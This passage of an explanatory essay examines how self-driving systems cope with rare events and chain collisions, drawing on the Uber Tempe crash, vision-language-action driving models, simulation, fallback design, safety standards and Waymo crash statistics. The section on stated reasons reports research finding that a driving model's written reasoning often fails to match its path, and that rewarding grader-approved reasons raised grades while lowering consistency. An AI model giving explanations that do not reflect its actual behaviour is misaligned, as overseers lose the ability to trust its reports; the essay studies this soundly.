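| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
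| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and unknown | switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | into the car's path |

Each time the software changed its classification of the woman, it ignored her earlier positions when predicting where she would go, and usually treated her as stationary. When it classified her as a vehicle or bicycle long enough to detect movement, it assumed she would travel along the traffic lane, although she was walking across it the whole time.

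At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the woman, but by 1.2 seconds it was too late to do so. Uber had programmed the car to delay emergency braking for one second at this point, while the software checked that the danger was real and the operator had a chance to act. The car didn't warn the operator that the delay had begun. Uber had added the delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. After the delay, the software could brake hard only if that would still prevent the collision. It was too late for that, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually with 0.2 seconds left. It hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

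The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. She had looked down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving, including most of the last six seconds. She took hold of the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators, and criticised the company for cutting each car's crew from two to one a few months earlier.

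### Which failures were of learning

The unstable classification fits the critics' account best. NTSB does not specify which parts of the software Uber had trained on examples, but classification is normally done by a learned model. A person pushing a bicycle is also the kind of case Koopman describes, a combination of familiar things that is awkward to handle as a whole. But NTSB attributes the failure partly to the software's design, which made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

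Most of the other failures came from rules that engineers had chosen. The software discarded an object's history when its label changed, treated unknown objects as stationary, and waited a second before braking. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, partly because the two sets of radars might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with that system on. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

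Different braking rules alone would have made a large difference, without any better training. Suppose the software had braked as hard as its rules allowed once it recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact. Under Uber's limit at the time on how quickly braking force could build up, the car would still have hit the pedestrian at about 35 mph. Under the looser limit Uber adopted after the crash, it would have hit her at about 23 mph, with roughly a third of the energy of the actual collision.

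The event was not rare either. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Its operators reported occasionally seeing people cross between junctions, and the company trained operators for it. In his 2018 slides, Koopman also described a pedestrian in the road as something to expect, and concluded that companies must keep their safety drivers alert.

The Tempe crash is therefore weak evidence that learned systems fail because situations are rare. It is better evidence that one uncertain label can cause errors in everything that depends on it. This matters in chain collisions, where labels should change as people fall and cars lock together. Software that started over at each change would lose track of people when they were in most danger.

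### People get surprised too

In response to the obvious objection that human drivers also do badly with surprises, Koopman says they usually "muddle through" when they meet something they have never seen before. He once saw a person at the side of the road and a dog standing on its hind legs in the middle of it, felt that something was wrong, and slowed down. The dog was straining against a cable leash that he couldn't see and would otherwise have driven into.

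This is a good example of common sense, but he had time to slow down and look again. A driver at the invented crossing would have about a second between the impacts, which is too little time to reason this way. Humans probably have the greatest advantage just before a crash, when a scene begins to look odd, and after it, when somebody has to work out whether a person is under the car.

The long-tail argument also implies a limit on how much a car can improve, which is different from how safe it is now. A car that faces 100,000 kinds of surprise could still crash less often than people if the surprises are rare enough in total. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman responds to the claim that safer-than-human is safe enough by calling a reduction in overall harm only the starting point. That is a reasonable position on what the public should accept, but it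 doesn't show that the cars cope worse than people do.

### Whether a new event needs a new response

A more technical objection is that a new event may not require a new response from the car. Braking is a sensible response to a skidding hatchback, a fallen tree or a loose wheel. For a car that brakes for anything solid in its path, these are all one type, so the unseen share is smaller. This is the strongest objection to the arithmetic because it challenges the count of types, on which everything else depends.

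Critics can answer that the car must still recognize that something is in its path, which the Cruise model failed to do with the bus. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) similarly argues that sensors and fast reactions make safety possible but do not guarantee it. Braking can also be the wrong response, as it was for the robotaxi that stopped in front of the Prius.

Making a car brake more readily also has risks. Cummings points to "phantom braking", in which a car brakes hard for no apparent reason and may cause a collision behind it. In May 2022, NHTSA told Tesla that it had received 758 complaints about this in Model 3 and Model Y cars, which have human drivers. Uber's one-second delay was an attempt to avoid the same problem, but filtering out false alarms risks ignoring a real hazard.

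### One fault in every car

Another reply is that a company can correct a fault in every car at once. After Tempe, Uber changed its software so that it kept an object's history, allowed for people crossing anywhere, and braked without the delay. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the September 2018 version recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped in time. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) describes a more systematic approach, in which the supplier uses generative AI and other tools to find rare failures and target them in training.

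Replaying a known crash shows only that the company has fixed how its system handles that crash. If much of the danger comes from many different rare events, each correction removes only a tiny part of it. Koopman adds that retraining sometimes fails even for a known problem, citing an unsuccessful attempt to teach Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He expects artificial training data to help but thinks it probably won't be enough.

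Central control also means that the cars share their faults. On the night of the crash, Uber's other Volvos of the same model were running the same software, so any of them might have made the same mistake. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) argues that a company relying on quick responses to near misses to prevent a serious crash would have to deal with "correlated activation of edge cases", meaning many cars meeting the same problem at the same time.

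Suppose a fleet has 2,000 cars, and each meets a troublesome situation on one day in a thousand. If the cars meet it independently, about two are affected each day, and a company that notices at once and needs a week to correct the fault will have about 14 incidents. But if the trigger is a power cut that turns off every traffic light in the city, all 2,000 cars meet it on the same day, before the company can correct anything. The long-run average is two cars a day in both cases, so the company could not tell them apart from a safety record built up over quiet months.

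Cars in the same fleet can all make the same mistake in a power cut, whereas human drivers' mistakes vary. Cummings describes a slower version of this problem, in which a fleet moves to a city with unfamiliar buses and every car becomes less reliable at detecting them. In an accident with several parties, two taxis from the same fleet might swerve into the same gap.

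## The view that systems can be designed for events nobody foresaw

In his arithmetic, Koopman treats each kind of surprise as a separate fault that engineers have to find and fix. Some engineers think they can prepare a car without finding them all. One way is to give the car enough general knowledge to work out what is happening in a scene no car has encountered before. NVIDIA, which makes chips and software for self-driving cars, and many university groups are developing models to do this. Another way is to make the car safe even when it can't work out what is happening, by having it detect that something is wrong, stop, and contact a person. This idea comes from older safety engineering, and the industry's standards rely on it. Waymo uses both approaches.

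### From camera images to a path

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a vision-language-action model that takes in camera images and produces a path for the car along with a short written reason.

The model uses the last two seconds of images. It cuts each image into small patches and converts them into 160 tokens, lists of numbers in the form a language model uses for pieces of words. A vision-language model processes these tokens together with the car's recent movements, then generates a sentence or two combining a description, a decision and a cause, for example that the car is nudging right to avoid construction barriers.

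A smaller network then produces the path by adjusting random numbers in five steps until they form a plausible series of accelerations and turns for the next six seconds. Its inputs include the images, the car's movements and the written reason, so the reason can influence the path without determining it.

NVIDIA keeps the reason short to limit the delay that Yu and colleagues warn about. The times below are for a powerful workstation chip, and the distances are for a car travelling at 50 km/h.

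| Step | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Converting the images | 3 ms | 0.05 m |
| Processing the scene | 17 ms | 0.2 m |
| Writing a reason of 40 tokens | 70 ms | 1.0 m |
| Producing the path | 9 ms | 0.1 m |
| Total | 99 ms | 1.4 m |

The taxi at the invented crossing had a metre to spare, but 40 tokens leave little room to consider what a saloon, a hatchback and a pedestrian might each do next.

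The training data has a similar gap. NVIDIA labelled 700,000 video clips with reasons, using other AI models for most of them and people for roughly a tenth. The human annotators had to pick the causes from the first two seconds of a clip, so that they could not explain a decision by something that happened after it. They then chose the decision from a list of 15, which includes yielding, changing lanes and pulling over but not an emergency swerve. The closest entry is briefly crossing the lane line to give a hazard more room.

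NVIDIA released a newer model, Alpamayo 2 Super, on 4 August 2026, according to its *LLM Info*. The model has about three times as many parameters as its predecessors and uses cameras on all sides of the car. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* mostly suggests uses away from the road, such as labelling data and teaching smaller models that fit in a car. Any benefit in traffic would therefore depend on how much of the larger model's ability the smaller ones retain.

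### Why general knowledge might help

A model trained on images and text from the web has probably encountered wrecks, ambulances and people lying on the ground, even if its driving data contains none. *SteerVLA* (Gao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) argues that such training gives vision-language models some common sense about rare events, but that they lack the experience needed to control a car.

In this design, one model reasons about the scene and issues an instruction, such as to slow down and wait for a gap, and a second model converts the instruction into steering and speed. In a simulated example, a crash blocks the lane ahead, and the car slows, waits and merges into the next lane when there is room. In another, the car in front drives around an obstruction on the wrong side of the road, and the reasoning model should infer that traffic in both directions is sharing one lane.

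These examples show that general knowledge is most likely to help when the crash has already happened and the car has several seconds to decide what to do.

Training a model to drive can also erase some of its earlier knowledge. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) compared driving models with the general-purpose models that share their language components. The driving models scored 2 to 34 percentage points lower on questions about what was causing a car's behaviour. Because the gap varied so widely, the loss seems to depend on the training method, and developers may be able to reduce it.

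### Does the stated reason steer the car?

A model can write a sensible reason and then do something else. During training, NVIDIA rewarded Alpamayo-R1 for reasons that another AI model graded highly. The average grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but a score for how often the path matched the reason fell from 0.62 to 0.53. Adding a reward for matching raised that score to 0.85.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, directly tested the connection between written reasoning and driving in four models, including AutoVLA and two versions of Alpamayo. They kept the images the same and changed the written reason, for example from nudging left around a truck to nudging right. They also reworded the reason without changing its meaning and subtracted the effect of that rewording, because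 any change of text can shift the path slightly.

Alpamayo 1.5 responded most strongly to a rewritten decision, which moved the end of its path by about 2.1 metres. Blanking the cameras moved it by 9.3 metres. Averaged along the whole path, rewriting the decision had 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras, and the effect was smaller in the other models. For AutoVLA and a model called ORION, deleting the reason or replacing it with filler had more effect than any change in its meaning.

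Blanking the cameras is an extreme case to compare against. A shift of 2.1 metres is not trivial, because a car needs to move only a few metres to pass a truck on the other side.

The researchers also checked whether unedited paths went in the direction stated in the models' reasoning. Alpamayo 1.5's path ended on the stated side in 71 of 155 scenes, no better than chance. This measure may misjudge small manoeuvres, because a car that nudges right around a truck on a road that bends left can finish on the left. AutoVLA's path matched in 187 of 202 scenes, even though changing the meaning of its reasons had little effect on its path. Its reasons and paths probably agree because both follow from the same images and route instructions.

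*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) had already suggested that such reasoning is a by-product, because removing it from training barely changed how well models planned. Chembu and colleagues likewise found that models' accuracy on questions about causes did not correlate with the accuracy of their planned paths.

Seo and Joa (2026) give a partial reply in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* They varied how strongly the written reason influenced Alpamayo 1.5's path in 300 simulated scenes. The model passed 243 scenes with the reason removed, 252 with it at normal strength, and 262 when a separate controller adjusted the strength at each step. They ran each scene only once per setting, so the nine-scene gap between no reason and normal strength could easily be chance. Their examples are clearer evidence that the reason has some influence, though not always a good one. In one example,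 the reason included a lane change that the road did not allow, and the planned path followed it.

Another possible remedy is to take the reasons from the planner that chose the path. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) uses a rule-based planner to choose the path and turns the planner's record of constraints and safety checks into the written reason. A model then trains on both the paths and the reasons. The reasons in the training data therefore truly explain the paths, but the trained model could still learn to produce the two independently. The planner's rules also may not help in a scene that nobody foresaw.

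The objection counts more against the explanations than against the driving. A model may have learned useful things about crashes from the web and may use them to choose a path, even if its written reasons don't reflect this. But engineers can't treat a sentence about braking for a saloon as evidence that the car will brake for one, so the written reasons are a poor safety check.

### Accidents that never happened

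Developers can also make rare events more familiar to a system by generating examples of them. Older simulators rebuild scenes from recorded drives, which limits how far a simulated car can depart from the original route. NVIDIA's tests of Alpamayo-R1 excluded events in which the car strayed more than 4 metres from the recorded path, because the reconstructed images become unreliable. Four metres is little more than the width of a lane, so a hard swerve could take the car past that limit. The other road users in the 75 test scenes followed their recorded movements and could not react to the car.

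In February 2026, Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, a simulator that generates its scenes (Waymo, 2026). It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large collection of videos to generate interactive 3D environments. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar readings as well as camera images. The driving software responds to this simulated sensor data, and the world model then generates what the sensors would detect after that response.

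Engineers can change what the Waymo car does in the scene to test whether another manoeuvre would have worked. They can also move other road users, alter the road layout and change the traffic lights. They can describe a change in words, such as snow or nightfall, or request a whole new scene. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded street and a broken-down truck facing the wrong way.

An engineer could recreate the invented accident by starting with a recording of the crossing, adding the saloon and making it run the red light. Combining ten speeds and ten arrival times for the saloon with five positions for the pedestrian would give 500 versions, more than any fleet could collect from real crashes of this kind. In many of these versions, the taxi would have to choose between bad options.

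NVIDIA is working on similar tools. OmniDreams generates camera views for manoeuvres that nobody recorded. AlpaGym, a training system, adds simulated traffic that reacts to the car, so a model can learn from the consequences of its own braking and steering. Reactive traffic is especially important for accidents with several parties, because one driver's response can create an emergency for another.

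Simulation is limited because a generated accident can contain only what the world model can produce. If events beyond the model's range make up 2% of all the odd events a fleet meets, even a billion generated scenes will not reduce the unseen share below 2%. People also have to choose what to generate, so they still face some of the problem of listing surprises in advance.

A generated crash that looks realistic may be physically wrong. The direction the hatchback skids depends on its weight, tyres and point of impact, which are all hard to judge from video. If the generated hatchback regularly slides the wrong way, the taxi may learn to steer into the path of a real one. Waymo's announcement gives no measurements comparing generated events with real ones. None of the scenes it describes is a collision between two other vehicles, although one shows the car ahead driving into tree branches.

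Waymo says Genie 3 can generate events that its fleet never recorded, because the model has learned from far more than Waymo's own driving. The company can also convert ordinary dashcam videos into simulations with camera and lidar data, which it considers the most realistic option. Waymo's examples are scenic drives, but the same method could in principle use the many pile-ups that drivers have filmed. Each simulation would then start with real events, and the model would have to generate only what happened after the taxi acted differently from the car that filmed them.

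### Detecting trouble without a diagnosis

Fallback requires much less understanding of the scene. A lift has brakes that grip its rails whenever it descends too fast, whether the cable has snapped or the motor has failed. The brakes respond to speed, so designers don't have to list every possible cause. A self-driving car can use the same principle if it has a reliable sign that something is wrong and a response that is safe in most cases.

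A sign that the system should fall back is harder to find in a car than in a lift. Under the taxonomy that defines the levels of automation, a failure that affects driving or a departure from the operating conditions triggers fallback. Neither applies to the taxi at the hypothetical crossing until something hits it, because its equipment works and it is on a road where the company allows it to drive. Developers therefore need a third trigger, for situations that the software can't handle even when it is working properly.

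*When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) lists several ways to detect such situations while the system is running. Some methods look for unusual sensor data or for internal signals that tend to precede failures, and others use a language model to monitor the scene. A simpler check compares the software's recent forecasts with what happened next.

Suppose the saloon's impact pushes the hatchback sideways at 20 km/h, or 5.6 m/s. The taxi had forecast that the hatchback would continue straight ahead. After 0.18 seconds, the hatchback is a metre from its forecast position, which triggers an alarm set at one metre. The taxi has travelled 2.5 metres by then. An error that large is reason to brake, even if the system hasn't identified a crash.

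An alarm set at 30 centimetres would go off sooner, but it would cause phantom braking, because ordinary drivers often depart from a forecast by that much. Some alarms can also miss errors that the model makes with high confidence. For example, a check that used only the model's output would have found nothing wrong in the Cruise robotaxi that hit a bus.

After an alarm, the car can slow down, pull over, stop in its lane or brake as hard as it can. From 50 km/h, a gentle stop at 2 m/s² takes about 7 seconds and 48 metres, while a hard stop at 7 m/s² takes about 2 seconds and 14 metres. The taxi would collide with the hatchback in about one second, so it can't reach a minimal risk condition in time, although braking still makes the collision less severe.

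### What remote staff can and cannot do

In remote assistance, unlike remote driving, staff only supply information or advice. A worker might confirm that a lane is closed, explain that a police officer is waving the car through, or suggest a route around a wreck. The software still has to check that the route is clear and drive the car.

Under this arrangement, a moving car still has a driver if the connection is lost, but staff can't rescue the car from an imminent collision. They have to receive the request and the video, then take in a scene they weren't watching. If that takes five seconds in total, a car at 50 km/h travels 69 metres before their answer arrives. The events at the crossing would have ended four seconds before that.

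Remote staff can do more once the car has stopped, as one did after the collision in Santa Monica. They can talk to passengers, tell the emergency services which doors to open and look for someone lying near the car, as long as the cameras still work and cover the right area.

### What the safety standards require

Traditional standards for vehicle electronics deal mainly with faults, such as a broken sensor or a software error. ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers systems that work as intended but are still dangerous because their design is inadequate for the situation. Uber's car in Tempe is an example, because its radar worked but its software was not designed for what the pedestrian did.

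The standard divides situations by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. For known hazards, developers have to analyze the problem, change the design and test the result. For unknown hazards, they have to search using varied tests and keep monitoring after release. The goal is to reduce both kinds of hazard until the remaining risk is acceptable. Developers don't have to find every hazard, but they have to justify what they count as acceptable.

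Developers who follow UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, must write a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough, with evidence for each claim. The standard lists many hazards and design questions for them to address, but doesn't prescribe a technology or a maximum crash rate. Developers must also measure whether their assumptions hold on the road. For example, a company that claims its cars detect unfamiliar situations 99% of the time would need a way to find out about the 1% they miss.

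Koopman, the best-known critic of learned systems, led the drafting of UL 4600, which sets out an approach meant to contain their failures. His criticism is compatible with that approach. If engineers can't find every surprise in advance, a company needs a convincing account of what its cars will do when one appears, and a way to learn from it quickly.

Meeting either standard does not show that a particular car would handle a chain collision well. A developer can follow the process carefully and still underestimate an unknown hazard, because the evidence about unknown hazards comes from the same tests and road driving that have not yet revealed them.

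### When stopping is dangerous

A stopped car can still be hit. A taxi that stops in its lane just after a collision may be in the path of the next car, whose driver can't see the wreck beyond it. Stopping on a railway crossing or beside a burning vehicle is also dangerous, and stopping across the entrance to a fire station could block fire engines.

Choosing a safe place to stop requires some of the understanding that the fallback was meant to make unnecessary. The car must detect where the road is, what is behind it and whether the shoulder is free, and after a violent impact it may have to do so with damaged sensors.

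Supporters of fallback reply that a car has to stop in its lane only as a last resort, when it is too badly damaged to continue slowly to a shoulder or side street. They also expect ordinary collision avoidance to handle the second between the impacts, and fallback and remote assistance to handle the minutes afterwards. This division of labour is reasonable, and it means the lack of time to call for help during the crash matters less.

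It also leaves the most difficult decision until after the crash. A taxi blocking an ambulance should move, but one with a person underneath it should stay still. Reasoning models might help tell these cases apart, since a stopped car has time for several seconds of computation. But if no camera shows the person, neither a model nor a remote worker can decide safely from the images alone.

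## What crash rates show about collisions that follow other collisions

Crash records from public roads can test all three views. Waymo publishes the most complete set for driverless cars and counts secondary crashes separately. Its cars do much better than human drivers overall, but their advantage is smaller in secondary crashes, and the counts alone don't explain why.

### How the comparison works

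The crash counts come from reports that companies file with NHTSA under the Standing General Order, a rule in force since 2021. The agency wanted the reports mainly to find defects and decide on recalls, so researchers have to adapt the data to calculate crash rates. For the first four years, companies had to report even trivial damage. Since 16 June 2025, according to Waymo (2025), they have had to report a crash without injuries only if it caused more than $1,000 of damage, involved a single vehicle, or involved the automated car striking something. The reports can therefore leave out minor crashes in which another vehicle ran into the automated car. No database of human crashes has a rule like this, so Waymo stopped comparing crashes with minor damage. Companies must still report every crash with an injury or an airbag deployment, and Waymo's main comparisons use those.

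The reports contain no mileage, but Waymo publishes its rider-only miles, which its cars drive with no human driver in the vehicle. Through June 2026, these totaled 271.3 million: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta.

Waymo's researchers calculate the human benchmark by dividing the number of crashes in police records by the miles people drive in the same counties, leaving out freeways and vehicles such as lorries. They then multiply that rate by Waymo's mileage to get the number of crashes people would have had over the same distance.

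The researchers adjust the human benchmark for location, because busy districts have more crashes per mile. In a hypothetical city, human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles in the centre and 2 in the suburbs. They drive a quarter of their miles in the centre, so they average 3. A robotaxi fleet drives three quarters of its miles in the centre, and human drivers with the same mix would average 5. If the fleet has 4, its rate is a third higher than the human benchmark before the adjustment and a fifth lower after it. Waymo can't make the same adjustment for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages.

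A second adjustment accounts for injury crashes that are not reported to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo raises the recorded number for human drivers by 47% (1 ÷ 0.68). Without this adjustment, Waymo's cars would have 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers instead of 82%. Waymo does not adjust the figures for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those comparisons probably favour human drivers a little.

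Waymo counts the vehicles in crashes instead of the crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide. Together they have had one crash in 200 miles, but each has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that drives 100 miles and hits another car has the same record as either driver, but would look twice as dangerous compared with a rate of one crash per 200 miles. In 2022, American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. The difference is especially large for accidents with several vehicles, since five drivers who each cover 100 miles and then collide in one pile-up have a single crash in 500 miles between them.

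### Secondary crashes against the rest

Over the 271.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes with an injury than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with a serious or fatal injury (about three instead of 58). The counts include crashes regardless of fault. The reduction varies greatly by type of crash.

| Crashes with any injury | Human benchmark | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
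| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% fewer |
| Two vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% fewer |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% fewer |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% fewer |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% fewer |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | 59% fewer |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% fewer |
| All types | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% fewer |

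The totals follow from Waymo's overall result of 841 fewer crashes, and they include some smaller types that the table omits.

Secondary crashes make up about 13% of Waymo's injury crashes (23 of 183), but would have made up about 5% of human drivers' (55 of 1,024). Waymo's share is higher because its other types of crash are further below the human figures. Among crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle, the shares are about 24% for Waymo and 7% for human drivers. Waymo's cars had 19 of these secondary crashes where human drivers would have had 30, a difference Waymo doesn't mark as statistically significant. The count of 19 has a margin of error from about 11 to just under 30, and the human figure is also an estimate.

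The difference in injury crashes is too large to attribute to chance. If the benchmark of 55 is treated as exact, a count of 23 is compatible with a true reduction of 37% to 73%. The top of that range is still below the 82% reduction for all crash types combined.

Much of the 59% comes from the correction for unreported crashes. Without it, the benchmark would be about 37, and Waymo's 23 would be 38% below it, with a margin of error from 8% to 61%. The national correction may well be too large for these crashes, because one that involves several damaged cars and an injured person is likely to be reported to the police. Waymo's cars probably still have fewer secondary crashes than human drivers, but how many fewer is uncertain.

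Waymo's advantage was larger in an earlier edition of the data, which covered 170.7 million miles through December 2025. In that edition, Waymo had 11 secondary injury crashes where human drivers would have had 35, or 69% fewer. In the first half of 2026, it had 12 more where human drivers would have had 20, or 40% fewer. Its advantage in intersection crashes did not shrink in those six months, with 5 crashes where human drivers would have had 142. Chance alone would produce a shift as large as the one in secondary crashes about one time in eleven, and 8 of the 12 new crashes were already in Waymo's next edition, so a short run of bad luck is plausible. Another year of data should show whether that explains the change.

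A weakness in handling secondary crashes would barely change overall crash rates. Waymo argues that its rates could not be so low if its cars failed to handle many of the challenging situations that people meet in a lifetime of driving. That argument is good for common emergencies, such as a car running a red light, but weak for secondary crashes, because there are so few of them. If Waymo's cars had been as prone to secondary crashes as people, with 55 instead of 23, its overall reduction in injury crashes would have been 79% instead of 82%. If they had been twice as prone as people, the reduction would still have been 74%.

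*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers, found the same pattern in the first 56.7 million miles, through January 2025. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers, with a margin of error from 87% to 99%. They also had significantly fewer secondary crashes with injuries, and did not do significantly worse than people in any crash type. But only two crashes had caused a serious or fatal injury, and both were secondary.

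Two cases are too few to support a percentage, but they suggest that as a fleet causes fewer crashes, a growing share of its worst crashes will begin with someone else's collision.

### An outside check

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, repeated the comparison for IIHS with a different method. They began with 1,692 reports filed by all operators under the Standing General Order from July 2021 to December 2024. These reports covered 977 incidents, because companies file updates and contractors file separate reports of the same event. The researchers then removed incidents that happened off public roads, those with a human driving, and those that weren't really crashes, such as a car running over small debris, which left 736.

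The researchers read each narrative and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police about the crash if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no famous name, rather than estimating how many crashes people fail to report. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22% of the crashes, and counted every "maybe" against the automated cars. The reports mention police involvement in 68% of the "yes" crashes, 42% of the "maybes" and 16% of the rest, which suggests that the judgements are sensible, if rough.

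Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. That comparison includes crashes that only damaged property. For crashes with an injury, Teoh and colleagues found 81% fewer, almost the same as the 82% Waymo itself reported.

The San Francisco results are harder to reconcile. Teoh and colleagues found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes there, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. Part of the gap again comes from counting different types of crash, since Teoh and colleagues found 76% fewer injury crashes, although that figure includes only five Waymo crashes. Most of the rest comes from which human drivers Waymo is compared with.

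| San Francisco, injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's data hub | 6.71 | 0.67 | 90% fewer |
| Teoh and colleagues | 1.27 | 0.31 | 76% fewer |

Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area, including Oakland and quieter places around the bay, although Waymo's cars drove mainly in the city itself during those years. Waymo's benchmark gives most weight to the streets where its cars drive most. Its human rate is higher partly because it corrects for unreported crashes, but without that correction the rate would still be 4.56, more than three times the IIHS figure. The two studies' rates for Waymo also differ, because the IIHS team left out minor complaints of pain that they thought nobody would have reported.

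Waymo has also pointed out that California police records miss many crashes that only damage property, which would make human drivers look safer than they are. That can't be the main explanation, because Teoh and colleagues found 71% fewer crashes in Los Angeles, which is also in California. The 35% figure is probably too low for the streets that Waymo's cars use. The 90% figure depends on a model of local risk that Waymo's researchers developed, although they published the method and the data.

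In its study, the IIHS made its own judgements but relied on Waymo for the mileage and on the operators for the crash narratives. About half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, which reduces injuries regardless of how well the cars drove. Waymo replies that its measure includes injuries to anyone in the crash, and that the reduction in airbag deployments, which happen whether or not anyone is inside, is about as large.

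Insurance claims provide another check, because they don't depend on police reports. Waymo describes a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re that covered about 25 million miles and found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than for human drivers. Compared with drivers of recent car models, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%. These were claims by other people against the car's insurer, so they mostly reflect crashes for which the car was at least partly to blame. In a chain collision, the blame usually falls on whoever started it, so a robotaxi could handle such events badly without attracting many claims.

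### What the counts leave out

Teoh and colleagues also sorted crashes by the number of vehicles involved. Waymo's driverless cars were in nine crashes involving three or more vehicles, or 0.18 per million miles, compared with 0.63 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 72% lower (margin of error 45% to 85%), similar to the 64% difference for two-vehicle crashes. On this measure, Waymo's cars show no particular weakness in accidents with several parties.

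Both results can be right because they measure different things. A count of crashes with three or more vehicles includes chains in which a Waymo is one of the first two vehicles to collide. Waymo's cars seldom start a crash, which lowers that count. A count of secondary crashes leaves out those cases and focuses on crashes in which the Waymo is the third party, like the taxi at the invented crossing. Neither count includes an accident in which a swerving car narrowly misses everyone.

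The secondary category also doesn't distinguish a car that responded badly from one that had no chance to respond. A taxi waiting at a red light when a wreck slides into it counts the same as a taxi that drives into a wreck it could have seen for five seconds. Crashes like the first may be more common. Teoh and colleagues examined 20 police-reportable crashes, across all operators, that involved three or more vehicles. The automated car was the striking vehicle in none of them, and they judged that it might have been the main contributor in one. Waymo's cars were standing still in 28 of the 64 driverless crashes.

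This would explain why secondary crashes and rear-end crashes have the smallest reductions in Waymo's data. In both, the outcome often depends on what another driver does. A car can avoid hitting the vehicle ahead far more reliably than it can avoid being hit from behind. In the IIHS figures for two-vehicle rear-end crashes, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often, and the second difference may be due to chance.

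A car with little blame for a crash may still have had better options. For example, a taxi could leave more room ahead at a red light so that it can pull forward when a car approaches too fast from behind. Neither Waymo's counts nor the IIHS categories show how often a Waymo could have avoided a crash this way but didn't.

The injuries in a secondary crash may also have happened before the car became involved. Waymo classifies each crash by the worst injury to anyone in the whole sequence. If the saloon at the crossing injures the hatchback's driver and the hatchback then rolls gently into the taxi's bumper, the taxi is counted as having had a secondary crash with an injury. The airbag figures suggest that such cases are common. Airbags deployed in about 80 of the crashes that involved a Waymo, but in the Waymo itself in only about 13. In at least some of the 19 secondary crashes with airbag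 deployments, therefore, the airbags must have deployed only in other vehicles. The human benchmark follows the same rule, so the comparison is fair, but a secondary crash with an injury was not necessarily a hard impact for the Waymo.

Crash data leave out successes. When a taxi brakes early and avoids a wreck, nobody files a report, so the data show how often cars were in secondary crashes but not how often they could have been. The human benchmark partly makes up for this, because drivers on the same streets should come across other people's crashes about as often per mile, so a lower rate of secondary crashes would mean avoiding more of them. However, Waymo's cars may do more of their driving at night, when crash rates are higher. In the IIHS study, 41% of their crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers. If Waymo's cars encounter more wrecks per mile than the average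 driver, the benchmark understates how well they avoid them.

A car can also contribute to a crash without touching anyone. If a Waymo brakes hard and the two cars behind it collide with each other, Waymo may have to report the crash to NHTSA, but it leaves the crash out of its comparison with human drivers. Police records omit vehicles that made no contact, so counting such cases only for Waymo would be unfair. As a result, neither side's figures cover this kind of harm.

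Finally, the figures cover only surface streets, because Waymo still has too few freeway miles to compare. They therefore exclude high-speed freeway pile-ups, which are among the accidents that leave a third or fourth car the least time to react.

### What a clean record proves

Some accidents are so rare that a fleet may never have had one. Simple arithmetic shows how much reassurance that offers. If a type of crash happens at random at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is e^(−*rn*). This chance falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. A fleet with no such crash in *n* miles can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate higher than this:

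upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

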